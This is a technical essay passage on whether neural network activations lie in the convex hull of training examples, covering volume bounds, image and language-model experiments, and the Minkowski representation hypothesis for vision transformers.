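Suppose the examples are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Shrinking the radius by 1 percent multiplies the ball's volume by 0.99ᵈ, which is about 0.0004 for d = 768. Almost every example therefore lies within 1 percent of the surface. An average of examples that point in different directions lies closer to the center than they do, where new examples almost never fall.

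We can turn this into a bound. If y is a weighted average of the examples x₁, …, xₙ, then y·y is the same weighted average of the products xᵢ·y, so at least one example has xᵢ·y ≥ y·y. That inequality is equivalent to

‖y − xᵢ/2‖ ≤ ‖xᵢ/2‖

so y lies in a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to xᵢ. The smaller ball has a radius of at most 1/2 and so at most 1/2ᵈ of the volume. There is one such ball for each example, and together they cover the hull, so the hull fills at most n/2ᵈ of the large ball. Sidorov (2018), in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer*, uses this bound, which he credits to Elekes.

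The probability that a new example falls in the hull of n examples in d dimensions is at most n/2ᵈ. For 250 million examples in 768 dimensions, this bound is less than 10⁻²²². A 50% probability would require at least 2⁷⁶⁷ examples, or about 8 × 10²³⁰.

The best-known statement of the problem uses a smaller number. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a threshold from Bárány and Füredi (1988) for N points drawn from a ball:

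N = 2^(d/2) / d

As they state it, when d grows, the probability that a new point falls in the hull tends to 0 if the number of points in the data set is below this threshold and to 1 if it is above. For d = 768 the threshold is about 5 × 10¹¹², which no data set will reach.

The statement's claim about larger samples can't be right. With 5 × 10¹¹² points, the bound n/2ᵈ still limits the probability to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁹. The exponent d/2 applies to the different question of whether all N points are corners of their own hull. Each point has a chance of at most N/2ᵈ of lying in the hull of the others, so the chance that any of them does is at most N²/2ᵈ, which stays small until N approaches 2^(d/2). The error doesn't affect the argument of Balestriero and colleagues, which needs only the claim about smaller samples, but it makes the required sample look far smaller than it is.

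To fill nearly all of the ball, the hull needs even more points, roughly d^(d/2) according to *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020). For 768 dimensions, that is about 10¹¹⁰⁸ points.

A hull needs far fewer points to contain the centre of a distribution than to contain most new examples. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) cites Wendel's result that, for distributions with a certain symmetry about the centre, the hull of 2d points in d dimensions has a 50% chance of containing the centre. In 768 dimensions, that is 1,536 points. A hull can therefore contain the centre, where almost no examples lie, and still exclude nearly every new example.

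### Experiments on images and learned features

Real data don't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also counted how many test images fall in the hull of the training images. They used images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They computed 512 features for each image, either by multiplying its pixels by random numbers or by running it through ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They then kept 10, 20 or 30 of those features, chosen at random.

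| Share of test images in the hull | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random projection | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| CIFAR, random projection | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| ImageNet, random projection | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| MNIST, trained ResNet18 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR, trained ResNet18 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet, trained ResNet18 | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Dropping coordinates can't move a point out of the hull, because the same convex weights reproduce the coordinates that remain. The shares of test images inside the hull for 30 coordinates are therefore upper limits on the shares for all 512. At most about 1 percent of ImageNet test images can lie in the hull of the full features, even with a million training images.

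The table also shows that the ball is a poor model of real data. For a million points in 30 dimensions, the bound n/2ᵈ is about 0.1 percent, yet 22 percent of the randomly projected ImageNet images fell in the hull. So we can't use the threshold to predict the share for a real network, although the share falls steeply as dimensions are added. When Balestriero and colleagues cropped or shrank the images to between 1 and 147 pixel values, the share also fell roughly exponentially as the number of values grew, and it was negligible well before the full image size.

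Data with few underlying degrees of freedom can have the same problem. Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions, and they still needed exponentially more samples as the number of dimensions grew. Points in a flat four-dimensional subspace needed no more samples, however large the surrounding space. The number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the affine hull, the smallest flat space that contains the data. Balestriero and colleagues claim that interpolation, by which they mean falling in the hull, almost surely never happens for any data set with more than 100 dimensions, but data in a low-dimensional flat subspace are an exception in their own experiment.

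They also warn against judging hull membership from a two-dimensional plot. They applied eight popular plotting techniques to the corners of high-dimensional cubes, and many corners appeared to lie among the others, even though no corner of a cube lies in the hull of the other corners.

Yousefzadeh found that all CIFAR-10 test images lay outside the hull of the training images, the farthest by about 3,500 units in pixel space. He compares this with the hull's diameter of 13,621 and calls the extrapolation moderate. But the diameter is the distance between the two most different training images. The average distance between two training images is 4,838, and 3,500 is about 72 percent of that.

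He found the same in the features of a trained ResNet, where every test image was outside the hull even in the last layer, which has only 64 coordinates. But real images are closer to the hull than random ones. When he shuffled the pixel values of the training and test images, the distances became much larger.

For one test image, the nearest hull point was a mixture of 26 training images, few enough to inspect. But moving an image to its nearest hull point changed the parts that show the main object. If this also happens with activations, the list of examples may omit what the reader wants explained.

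### Distance to the hull and distance to the nearest example

A yes-or-no test of whether a point lies in the hull is a poor guide to whether the point is realistic. Suppose all real activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and we have n examples spaced evenly around it. Their hull is a polygon with its corners on the circle. A new activation halfway along the arc between two neighbouring examples lies outside the polygon, at a distance of 1 − cos(180°/n). The centre of the circle lies inside the polygon, since it is the average of all the examples, yet it is at distance 1 from every example.

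| Point | In the hull? | Distance to hull, n = 7 | Distance to hull, n = 100 | Distance to nearest example, n = 7 | Distance to nearest example, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation between two examples | no | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Centre of the circle | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The hull test misclassifies both points no matter how many examples we collect. With 100 examples, the distance to the hull shows that the real activation is almost inside it, and the distance to the nearest example shows that the centre is unlike anything in the data.

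The circle also has a lower intrinsic dimension, the number of quantities needed to specify a point, than its affine hull. One angle specifies a point on the circle, but the affine hull is the plane. If we describe activations by their angles, a new angle between two old ones lies in the convex hull of the old angles.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied to Balestriero and colleagues in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He trained classifiers with 128 coordinates in their last hidden layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then trained an autoencoder to compress each activation to a few numbers and rebuild it. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. In these compressed codes, the vast majority of test images lay in the hull of the training images, and he concludes that the networks interpolate after all.

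The two findings are compatible because they concern different hulls. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is nonlinear, so an average of codes doesn't correspond to an average of activations, just as in deep archetypal analysis. His result is relevant to how networks generalise, but it doesn't identify examples whose activations average to the new example's.

When the codes had 16 numbers, about half of the test images fell in the hull, so he could compare images inside and outside it. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better predictor than hull membership of whether the network classified an image correctly. Membership helped in some cases, but not reliably across data sets and networks. Distance was less informative for the weakest networks, which were simple ones trained on CIFAR-10.

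Barbiero and colleagues had pointed out why this could happen. A test point just outside the hull may be close to known examples, while a point inside may lie in a region with very few. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) also reports that accuracy falls with distance from the training data, though predictions were already poor for new inputs fairly close to it. All of this evidence is about classification accuracy, which is only indirectly related to whether a person can interpret an activation.

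### Averages of real activations that are not realistic

The hull preserves every linear inequality that the data satisfy and any upper limit on length, but it doesn't preserve a lower limit on length. Every point on the circle satisfies x₁² + x₂² = 1, but at the centre this sum is 0.

The hull also doesn't enforce either-or rules. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for photographs taken by day and 1 for those taken by night. The hull includes the average of a day photograph and a night photograph, where this coordinate is 0.5. The network might use that value to represent dusk, or it might not use it, and we can't determine which from the hull.

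A documented case comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They reduced the activations at one layer to 64 coordinates and averaged them across questions with the same answer, which gave one average per day. The seven averages lay in calendar order around a closed curve. The researchers then moved the model's activation from one day's average to another's, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted through all seven.

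In the 64 coordinates, every point on the straight line is a weighted average of real activations, so it lies in the data hull. Yet the model's answers along the line were unlike its ordinary ones. Probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, whereas along the curve it passed through the days in order. Across this task and three similar ones, on months, letters and ages, the combined probability of all unrelated words near the middle of a straight line sometimes exceeded that of any single valid answer.

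Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs were from a second curve, fitted to the model's ordinary output probabilities, and summed the distances along each path. For weekdays the total was 0.93 on the straight lines and 0.34 on the first fitted curve, and for months it was 1.09 and 0.36. Some reasonable outputs count as unnatural by this measure. An even split between Monday and Thursday is far from the model's ordinary answers but may be what a half-and-half mixture should mean, though a high combined probability on unrelated words is harder to defend.

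They found something similar in a network that predicts the next frame of a simple game in which a car climbs a hill. When they decoded the midpoint between the internal states for two car positions, the image showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car. The car in the game is always in one place, and averaging the internal states for two positions need not give the state for a position between them.

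In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers and studied how it predicted the next one. For lists with an average of 300 or 700 and a standard deviation of 100, the model's predictions had about the right average and spread. The researchers then shifted individual activations for 300 halfway towards 700 by adding half the difference between the two groups' average activations. The predictions centred on 500 as intended, but their spread was much too wide. Following the curve of activations for intermediate averages kept the spread closer to 100. This is weaker evidence about hulls, because only the average of the shifted activations is certain to lie in the hull.

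### Residuals, relaxation and local mixtures

One response is to accept that real points lie outside the hull and report each reconstruction's distance from it, as SimplEx does with its corpus residual. Interpreting that distance requires a baseline, which held-out activations provide. If real activations usually lie 5 units from the hull, a reconstruction 4 units away is not suspicious.

We can also make this comparison without new data. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) relates the share of examples that are corners of the hull to the probability that a new example falls outside it. The two are related because each example was equally likely to be the last to arrive. We can therefore remove a random example, measure its distance to the hull of the rest, and repeat a few hundred times.

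When the set of examples is small, it also helps to split the residual into the part within the examples' affine hull and the part outside it. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) makes a similar distinction between points outside the convex hull but within the affine hull (extrapolation) and points outside both (hyperpolation). A corpus of 100 patients has an affine hull of at most 99 dimensions. If activations have 768 coordinates, nearly every new patient will differ from the corpus in ways that no weights can reproduce, even negative ones. Reducing that part of the residual requires more varied examples.

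Reporting the residual removes the guarantee, because someone has to decide how large a distance is acceptable. It also fails to flag the centre of the circle, where the residual is zero. The distance to the nearest example would flag the centre, but some averages far from every example may still be meaningful.

Relaxing the constraint slightly, to admit points within a distance δ of the hull, still leaves a firm limit. For 100 examples on the circle, δ = 0.0005 admits every real point. For CIFAR-10, δ would need to be about 3,500 to admit every test image, and a margin that large would also admit a great many other points. In high dimensions, even a modest margin adds a lot of volume. For example, increasing the radius of a 768-dimensional ball by 1 percent makes its volume about 2,000 times larger. Relaxing the constraint gives up exact shares and admits new unrealistic points, and it doesn't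 remove any of the unrealistic points already in the hull.

Local mixtures are the only one of the three remedies that removes points from inside the hull. They allow convex weights only on examples that are close to each other, such as the nearest neighbours of the activation being explained. Yousefzadeh notes that Vincent and Bengio used such hulls in 2002 to improve nearest-neighbour classification. With seven examples on the circle, mixtures of two adjacent examples stay at least 0.90 from the centre, whereas mixtures of two examples three steps apart can come as close as 0.22. Doubling the examples to 14 cuts the largest gap between the circle and the local mixtures from 0.10 to 0.025.

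Each local mixture is still a list of examples and shares, but its residual is at least as large as the full hull's, because the hull of a few neighbours lies within the full hull. The result also depends on how many neighbours we allow and how we measure closeness. Where examples are sparse, even the nearest ones may lie on opposite sides of a gap. Each activation also has its own set of neighbours, so there is no fixed dictionary, and a reader can't interpret an atom once and then follow it across many inputs.

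Following a fitted curve, as Wurgaft and colleagues did, stays even closer to the data but requires knowing in advance which quantity the curve represents. *Curveball Steering* (2026) suggests the effort is worthwhile when the data are strongly curved. On simulated data, straight-line edits failed badly in that case but worked about as well as curved ones when the data were nearly flat. Points on the curve between two examples can also lie outside the hull, as they do on the circle, and those points cannot be described by shares.

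## New combinations when concepts add together

In the three-picture example, an ordinary photograph of a dog in snow might well have the activation (1,1), which lies outside the triangle. The network may have added its responses to the dog and the snow. A reconstruction outside the data hull can therefore be an error, or it can combine familiar concepts in a way that the data do not include.

### Nine landmarks and 27 combinations

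Suppose a network describes each picture by three attributes, each with three pure types, or landmarks:

- animal: rabbit, fox or cat
- colour: brown, white or black
- texture: fluffy, smooth or wiry

An activation has nine coordinates, one for each landmark. For a brown fluffy rabbit, the coordinates for rabbit, brown and fluffy are 1 and the other six are 0. A picture can also be intermediate, such as half rabbit and half fox, but the three coordinates for each attribute are never negative and always sum to 1. The possible values of each attribute form a triangle in that attribute's own subspace.

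Choosing one landmark per attribute gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 pure combinations. They are the corners of a six-dimensional shape, since each triangle contributes two dimensions.

Now suppose the data include every combination except the brown fluffy rabbit. The other 26 each differ from it in at least one attribute, so they all satisfy

rabbit + brown + fluffy ≤ 2

and so does every weighted average of them. The sum for the missing corner is 3, which puts it outside the data hull. The nearest hull point, at a distance of 0.71, is an equal mixture of the six pictures that differ from it in exactly one attribute, such as the brown fluffy fox and the white fluffy rabbit. An archetypal SAE fitted to the 26 pictures without centring couldn't reach the missing corner either, because scaling a sum of these pictures changes all three attribute totals together.

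With separate convex weights for each attribute, we can produce the missing corner by giving rabbit, brown and fluffy a weight of 1 each. Seven pictures are enough to learn the effect of every landmark: a white smooth cat and the six that differ from it in one attribute. The hull of those seven fills only one ninetieth of the shape that the nine landmarks generate. The gap widens quickly with more attributes, since ten attributes with three landmarks each have 30 landmarks but 59,049 combinations.

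Signed weights on whole pictures can also produce the missing corner. The brown smooth rabbit plus the brown fluffy fox minus the brown smooth fox is exactly the brown fluffy rabbit, but this gives the brown smooth fox a weight of minus one.

This does not prove that the network would compute this activation for a real brown fluffy rabbit. If the network also had a feature specifically for brown rabbits, perhaps because many of them are hares, the sum of the three landmarks would not include it.

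### One list or a list for each attribute

The Minkowski sum of two sets P and Q, written P ⊕ Q, contains every sum of one point from P and one point from Q. If P is the segment from (0,0) to (1,0), covering all amounts of snow, and Q is the segment from (0,0) to (0,1), covering all amounts of dog, then P ⊕ Q is a square that includes (1,1). In the larger example, the Minkowski sum of the three triangles is the shape with 27 corners.

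The two constraints allow different reconstructions only when some of the 27 combinations are missing from the data, because the hull of all 27 equals this Minkowski sum.

Even with complete data, separate weights and a single list would describe a point differently. Suppose a picture is half rabbit and half fox, and half brown and half white. Separate weights give exactly that description. A single list could contain equal shares of a brown rabbit and a white fox, or equal shares of a white rabbit and a brown fox. Both lists are correct, but a reader of either would infer a pairing of animal and colour that the activation doesn't contain.

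Separate lists have a different weakness. The colour list must refer to part of each example's activation, because no picture has the activation "brown" without an animal and a texture. We could describe the missing brown fluffy rabbit by the animal part of a white smooth rabbit, the colour part of a brown smooth fox and the texture part of a white fluffy cat. Each part comes from a real example, but the whole isn't a weighted average of examples, so it isn't indexed by real examples in the sense used so far. The reader also has to trust the division into attributes.

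*The Polytopal Neural Network* (2026) takes the single-list approach. It gives each token, here a small region of an image, one set of convex weights over a shared set of landmarks. The classifier averages the tokens and applies an affine map, so each token's contribution to the prediction can be computed exactly. The weights don't divide that contribution into separate parts for animal, colour and texture.

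### The argument from attention

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues propose that the activations of vision transformers such as DINOv2 are Minkowski sums of this kind. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It divides a dictionary of archetypes into groups and has two conditions:

- The set of activations is P₁ ⊕ P₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Pₘ, where Pᵢ is the convex hull of group i.
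- Each activation is a sum of convex mixtures from only a few active groups.

For example, the activation for part of a rabbit might be the sum of a mixture of animals, a mixture of positions in the image and a mixture of depths.

These conditions are hard to meet together, because the full Minkowski sum includes points that combine contributions from every group. Fel, Wang and colleagues also describe the set as a union over different selections of groups, which avoids the conflict. But a union of convex sets needn't be convex, so the point halfway between two activations may fall outside it.

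Their main argument is about attention, the step in which a transformer moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a value vector for every token. To update a token, the head outputs a convex combination of these value vectors. The layer then multiplies each head's output by a matrix, which preserves weighted averages, and adds the results. With H heads, the attention output is

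y = W₁(average of head 1's values) + … + W_H(average of head H's values)

Suppose that, after this multiplication, one head averages (0,0) and (1,0) with weights 0.3 and 0.7, and another averages (0,0) and (0,1) with weights 0.1 and 0.9. Their outputs are (0.7,0) and (0,0.9), which add up to (0.7,0.9). The sum lies outside the triangle of the three pictures but inside the square.

The argument shows that attention outputs lie in a Minkowski sum, but the hypothesis also requires a dictionary of landmarks that all images share. Because the value vectors change from image to image, the argument establishes only landmarks specific to each image.

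The outputs may also fill only part of the Minkowski sum, so the network may never compute some of the combinations in it. The proof that the outputs fill the whole sum assumes that each head can produce any set of weights. An image in DINOv2-B has 261 tokens, but each head computes its scores from vectors with 64 coordinates, which is too few to produce every possible set of 261 weights. The heads also all work from the same token's activation, so their weights may not vary independently.

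Attention is also only one step in a layer. The network adds attention's output to the token's previous activation and then applies a nonlinear MLP, which the proof doesn't cover. Fel, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the normalisation steps between these operations are affine only if their scale is fixed, but in practice the scale depends on the input. They also don't claim to have matched individual heads to attributes such as colour or depth.

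### The evidence from DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues report three observations from the last layer of DINOv2-B on ImageNet validation images. They call the evidence preliminary and accept that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

They moved in a straight line from one token's activation to another's and soon left the region near real activations. A path through a chain of neighbouring tokens stayed close to the data, but it does so by construction, because every stop on it is a real activation. They interpret these results as support for a Minkowski sum, but a Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex, so a straight line between two of its points can't leave it. If activations filled such a set, the gap along the line would only mean that the sample has few points there. A union of several sums could explain a real gap, but so could a curved surface.

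With about ten archetypes per image, archetypal analysis reconstructed the tokens at least as accurately as an SAE, even though its reconstructions had to stay in the convex hull of the observed tokens. The task was easier for archetypal analysis, because its archetypes have to fit only the 261 tokens of one image, while an SAE's dictionary has to serve every image. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions, so principal component analysis with nine components would have a squared error at least as low. The result is good evidence that the tokens of one image lie close to a low-dimensional flat space. It can't show that several groups add together, because archetypal analysis uses only one group.

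Finally, they measured how strongly pairs of archetypes were active together. When they sorted the archetypes by clustering, the matrix of these measurements showed bright blocks, which they interpret as groups. The 2026 conference version of *Into the Rabbit Hull* makes such blocks a third condition of the hypothesis.

The 27 combinations show why this interpretation is uncertain. No pure picture is both a rabbit and a fox, so these landmarks are never active together, while rabbit and brown occur together in one combination out of nine. If attributes vary independently, an attribute's landmarks form a bright block only if there are pictures that mix them and many pictures that lack the attribute entirely. Otherwise, a bright block is more likely to contain things that often occur together, such as fur and ears, than alternatives such as rabbit and fox. In the same study, the matrix for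 an SAE with 32,000 atoms had no clear blocks.

Fel, Wang and colleagues also cite Park and colleagues, who found that categories in language models form polytopes. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in an ICLR poster that random concepts show the same geometry. This isn't surprising in a space with many dimensions, where a few randomly placed points are almost always the corners of their own convex hull. A comparison with random data would also make the evidence for DINOv2 more convincing, although the objection doesn't directly concern that model.

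### Concepts as regions

Many interpretability methods treat a concept as a direction, so moving an activation farther in that direction always means more of the concept. If the Minkowski hypothesis is right, a concept is a landmark or a region around several landmarks, and an activation expresses the concept by being close to that landmark or region. Fel, Wang and colleagues take this idea from Peter Gärdenfors, whose theory of conceptual spaces models concepts as convex regions.

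This gives steering a natural stopping point. To turn a white fluffy rabbit brown, we can subtract an amount t from its white coordinate and add t to its brown coordinate. At t = 1 the rabbit is fully brown. At t = 2 its white coordinate is −1 and its brown coordinate is 2, so it is no longer a mixture of colours and has moved past the brown landmark.

Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest this could explain why strong steering with SAE atoms stops helping or makes results worse. They illustrate the idea with a diagram, not an experiment. Any bounded region of normal activations would lead to the same prediction, so the failure of strong steering doesn't favour separate hulls over a single one.

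But the two constraints can stop a change at different points. If the data has no brown fluffy rabbit, the white fluffy rabbit already has rabbit + brown + fluffy = 2, the maximum in the data. Any step towards brown then leaves the data hull, while separate weights allow the whole change.

### When a new combination is an error

Using separate weights means assuming that every value of one attribute can occur with every value of another. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an example where this assumption would fail. It studies MolmoBot, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions.

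Some of its results are consistent with separate attributes. The positions of the robot's gripper and the target object each occupied a three-dimensional subspace. In houses not used for fitting, a linear readout from these subspaces explained 92 percent of the variance in the gripper's position and 75 percent in the object's.

The distance between gripper and target, however, is a single number that the model represents along two nearly perpendicular directions (cosine similarity 0.04). One covers distances from 15 to 70 centimetres, and the other covers shorter distances. The same procedure gave a similarity of 0.95 on synthetic activations with only one distance direction, so the procedure doesn't explain the separation. Removing 32 directions that predicted long distances reduced the variance explained at long range from 84 percent to almost zero, but the short-range readout still explained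 71 percent.

In an idealised version, the long-range reading stays at 15 whenever the target is closer than 15 centimetres, and the short-range reading stays at 15 whenever the target is farther away. The possible pairs of readings form an L with its corner at (15,15) and its ends at (15,0) and (70,15). A method that looked for independent subspaces might treat the readings as two attributes. Their Minkowski sum is a rectangle that includes (70,0), which would mean the target was both 70 centimetres away and touching the gripper.

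A single data hull correctly excludes this point but still admits other impossible pairs, such as (42.5,7.5), halfway between the ends of the L. A single data hull is too strict for the missing rabbit and better for the distance readings, and we can't tell from a missing combination alone which case we are in.

### Recovering the attributes from activations

Using separate weights requires knowing which landmarks belong together. Fel, Wang and colleagues argue that activations from one layer can't determine this. Their proof uses the support function of a set, which gives the largest value of u·x over the set for each direction u. The support function of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the individual sets' support functions, so splitting the Minkowski sum means splitting one function into several.

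They illustrate the ambiguity with a rectangle. A horizontal side of length 2 can be the sum of segments of length 0.5 and 1.5, or of many other pairs. But all the segments point in the same direction, so a reader would lose little by treating them as one attribute.

Their general proof also doesn't fully support its conclusion, because it subtracts one support function from another, and the difference may not be the support function of any set. A triangle, for instance, can be split into a sum only of smaller copies of itself. Since the three triangles that form the shape with 27 corners also lie in separate subspaces, the shape does determine them, apart from shifts and splits into smaller copies.

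When the subspaces overlap, even the number of attributes can be ambiguous. For example, the hexagon with corners (1,0), (2,0), (2,1), (1,2), (0,2) and (0,1) is the sum of two triangles. One has corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and the other has corners (1,1), (0,1) and (1,0). The hexagon is also the sum of three line segments, parallel to its three pairs of opposite sides. The same activations could therefore represent two attributes with three landmarks each or three attributes with two landmarks each. Overlap is unavoidable if the attributes together need more dimensions than the activation has.

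Missing data make recovery harder still, because the hull of the 26 combinations isn't the sum of the three triangles. A method can find the attributes only under the assumption that the missing combination is absent by accident.

Information from inside the network may help. *Into the Rabbit Hull* suggests using the attention weights and each head's output, taken before the layer adds the outputs together. This would show what each head contributes, though one head might handle several attributes, or several heads might handle the same one.

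Another approach is to look for groups among the atoms of an ordinary SAE. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) replace the convex groups with curved surfaces and assume that activations are sums of points from a few of these surfaces. They say they don't claim that real networks satisfy this assumption.

The paper tested the approach on synthetic data with 128 coordinates and known surfaces, using SAEs with 512 atoms. A small set of atoms represented each surface best when about four atoms were active at a time. When more were active, many redundant atoms shared each surface, a problem the paper calls dilution.

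They then recorded which atoms were active for each example and fitted an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of atoms tends to co-occur or exclude each other. The resulting groups matched the true surfaces, and decoding each group separately recovered its shape. Negative links are useful because alternatives within an attribute, such as rabbit and fox, may rarely be active together.

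On language models, the method found both new groups and groups that Bhalla and colleagues already knew from labelled data. They still consider such searches unreliable because many atoms respond to more than one concept. Convex weights may also be inappropriate within a group the method finds. If the group's values lie on a closed curve, as the days of the week do in Llama, their hull includes the empty region inside the curve.

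A held-out combination would test the additive assumption more directly. Researchers could learn the landmarks from images that include no brown fluffy rabbits, add the landmarks for brown, fluffy and rabbit, and compare the sum with the activation for a real photograph of a brown fluffy rabbit. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test of the Minkowski hypothesis on DINOv2.
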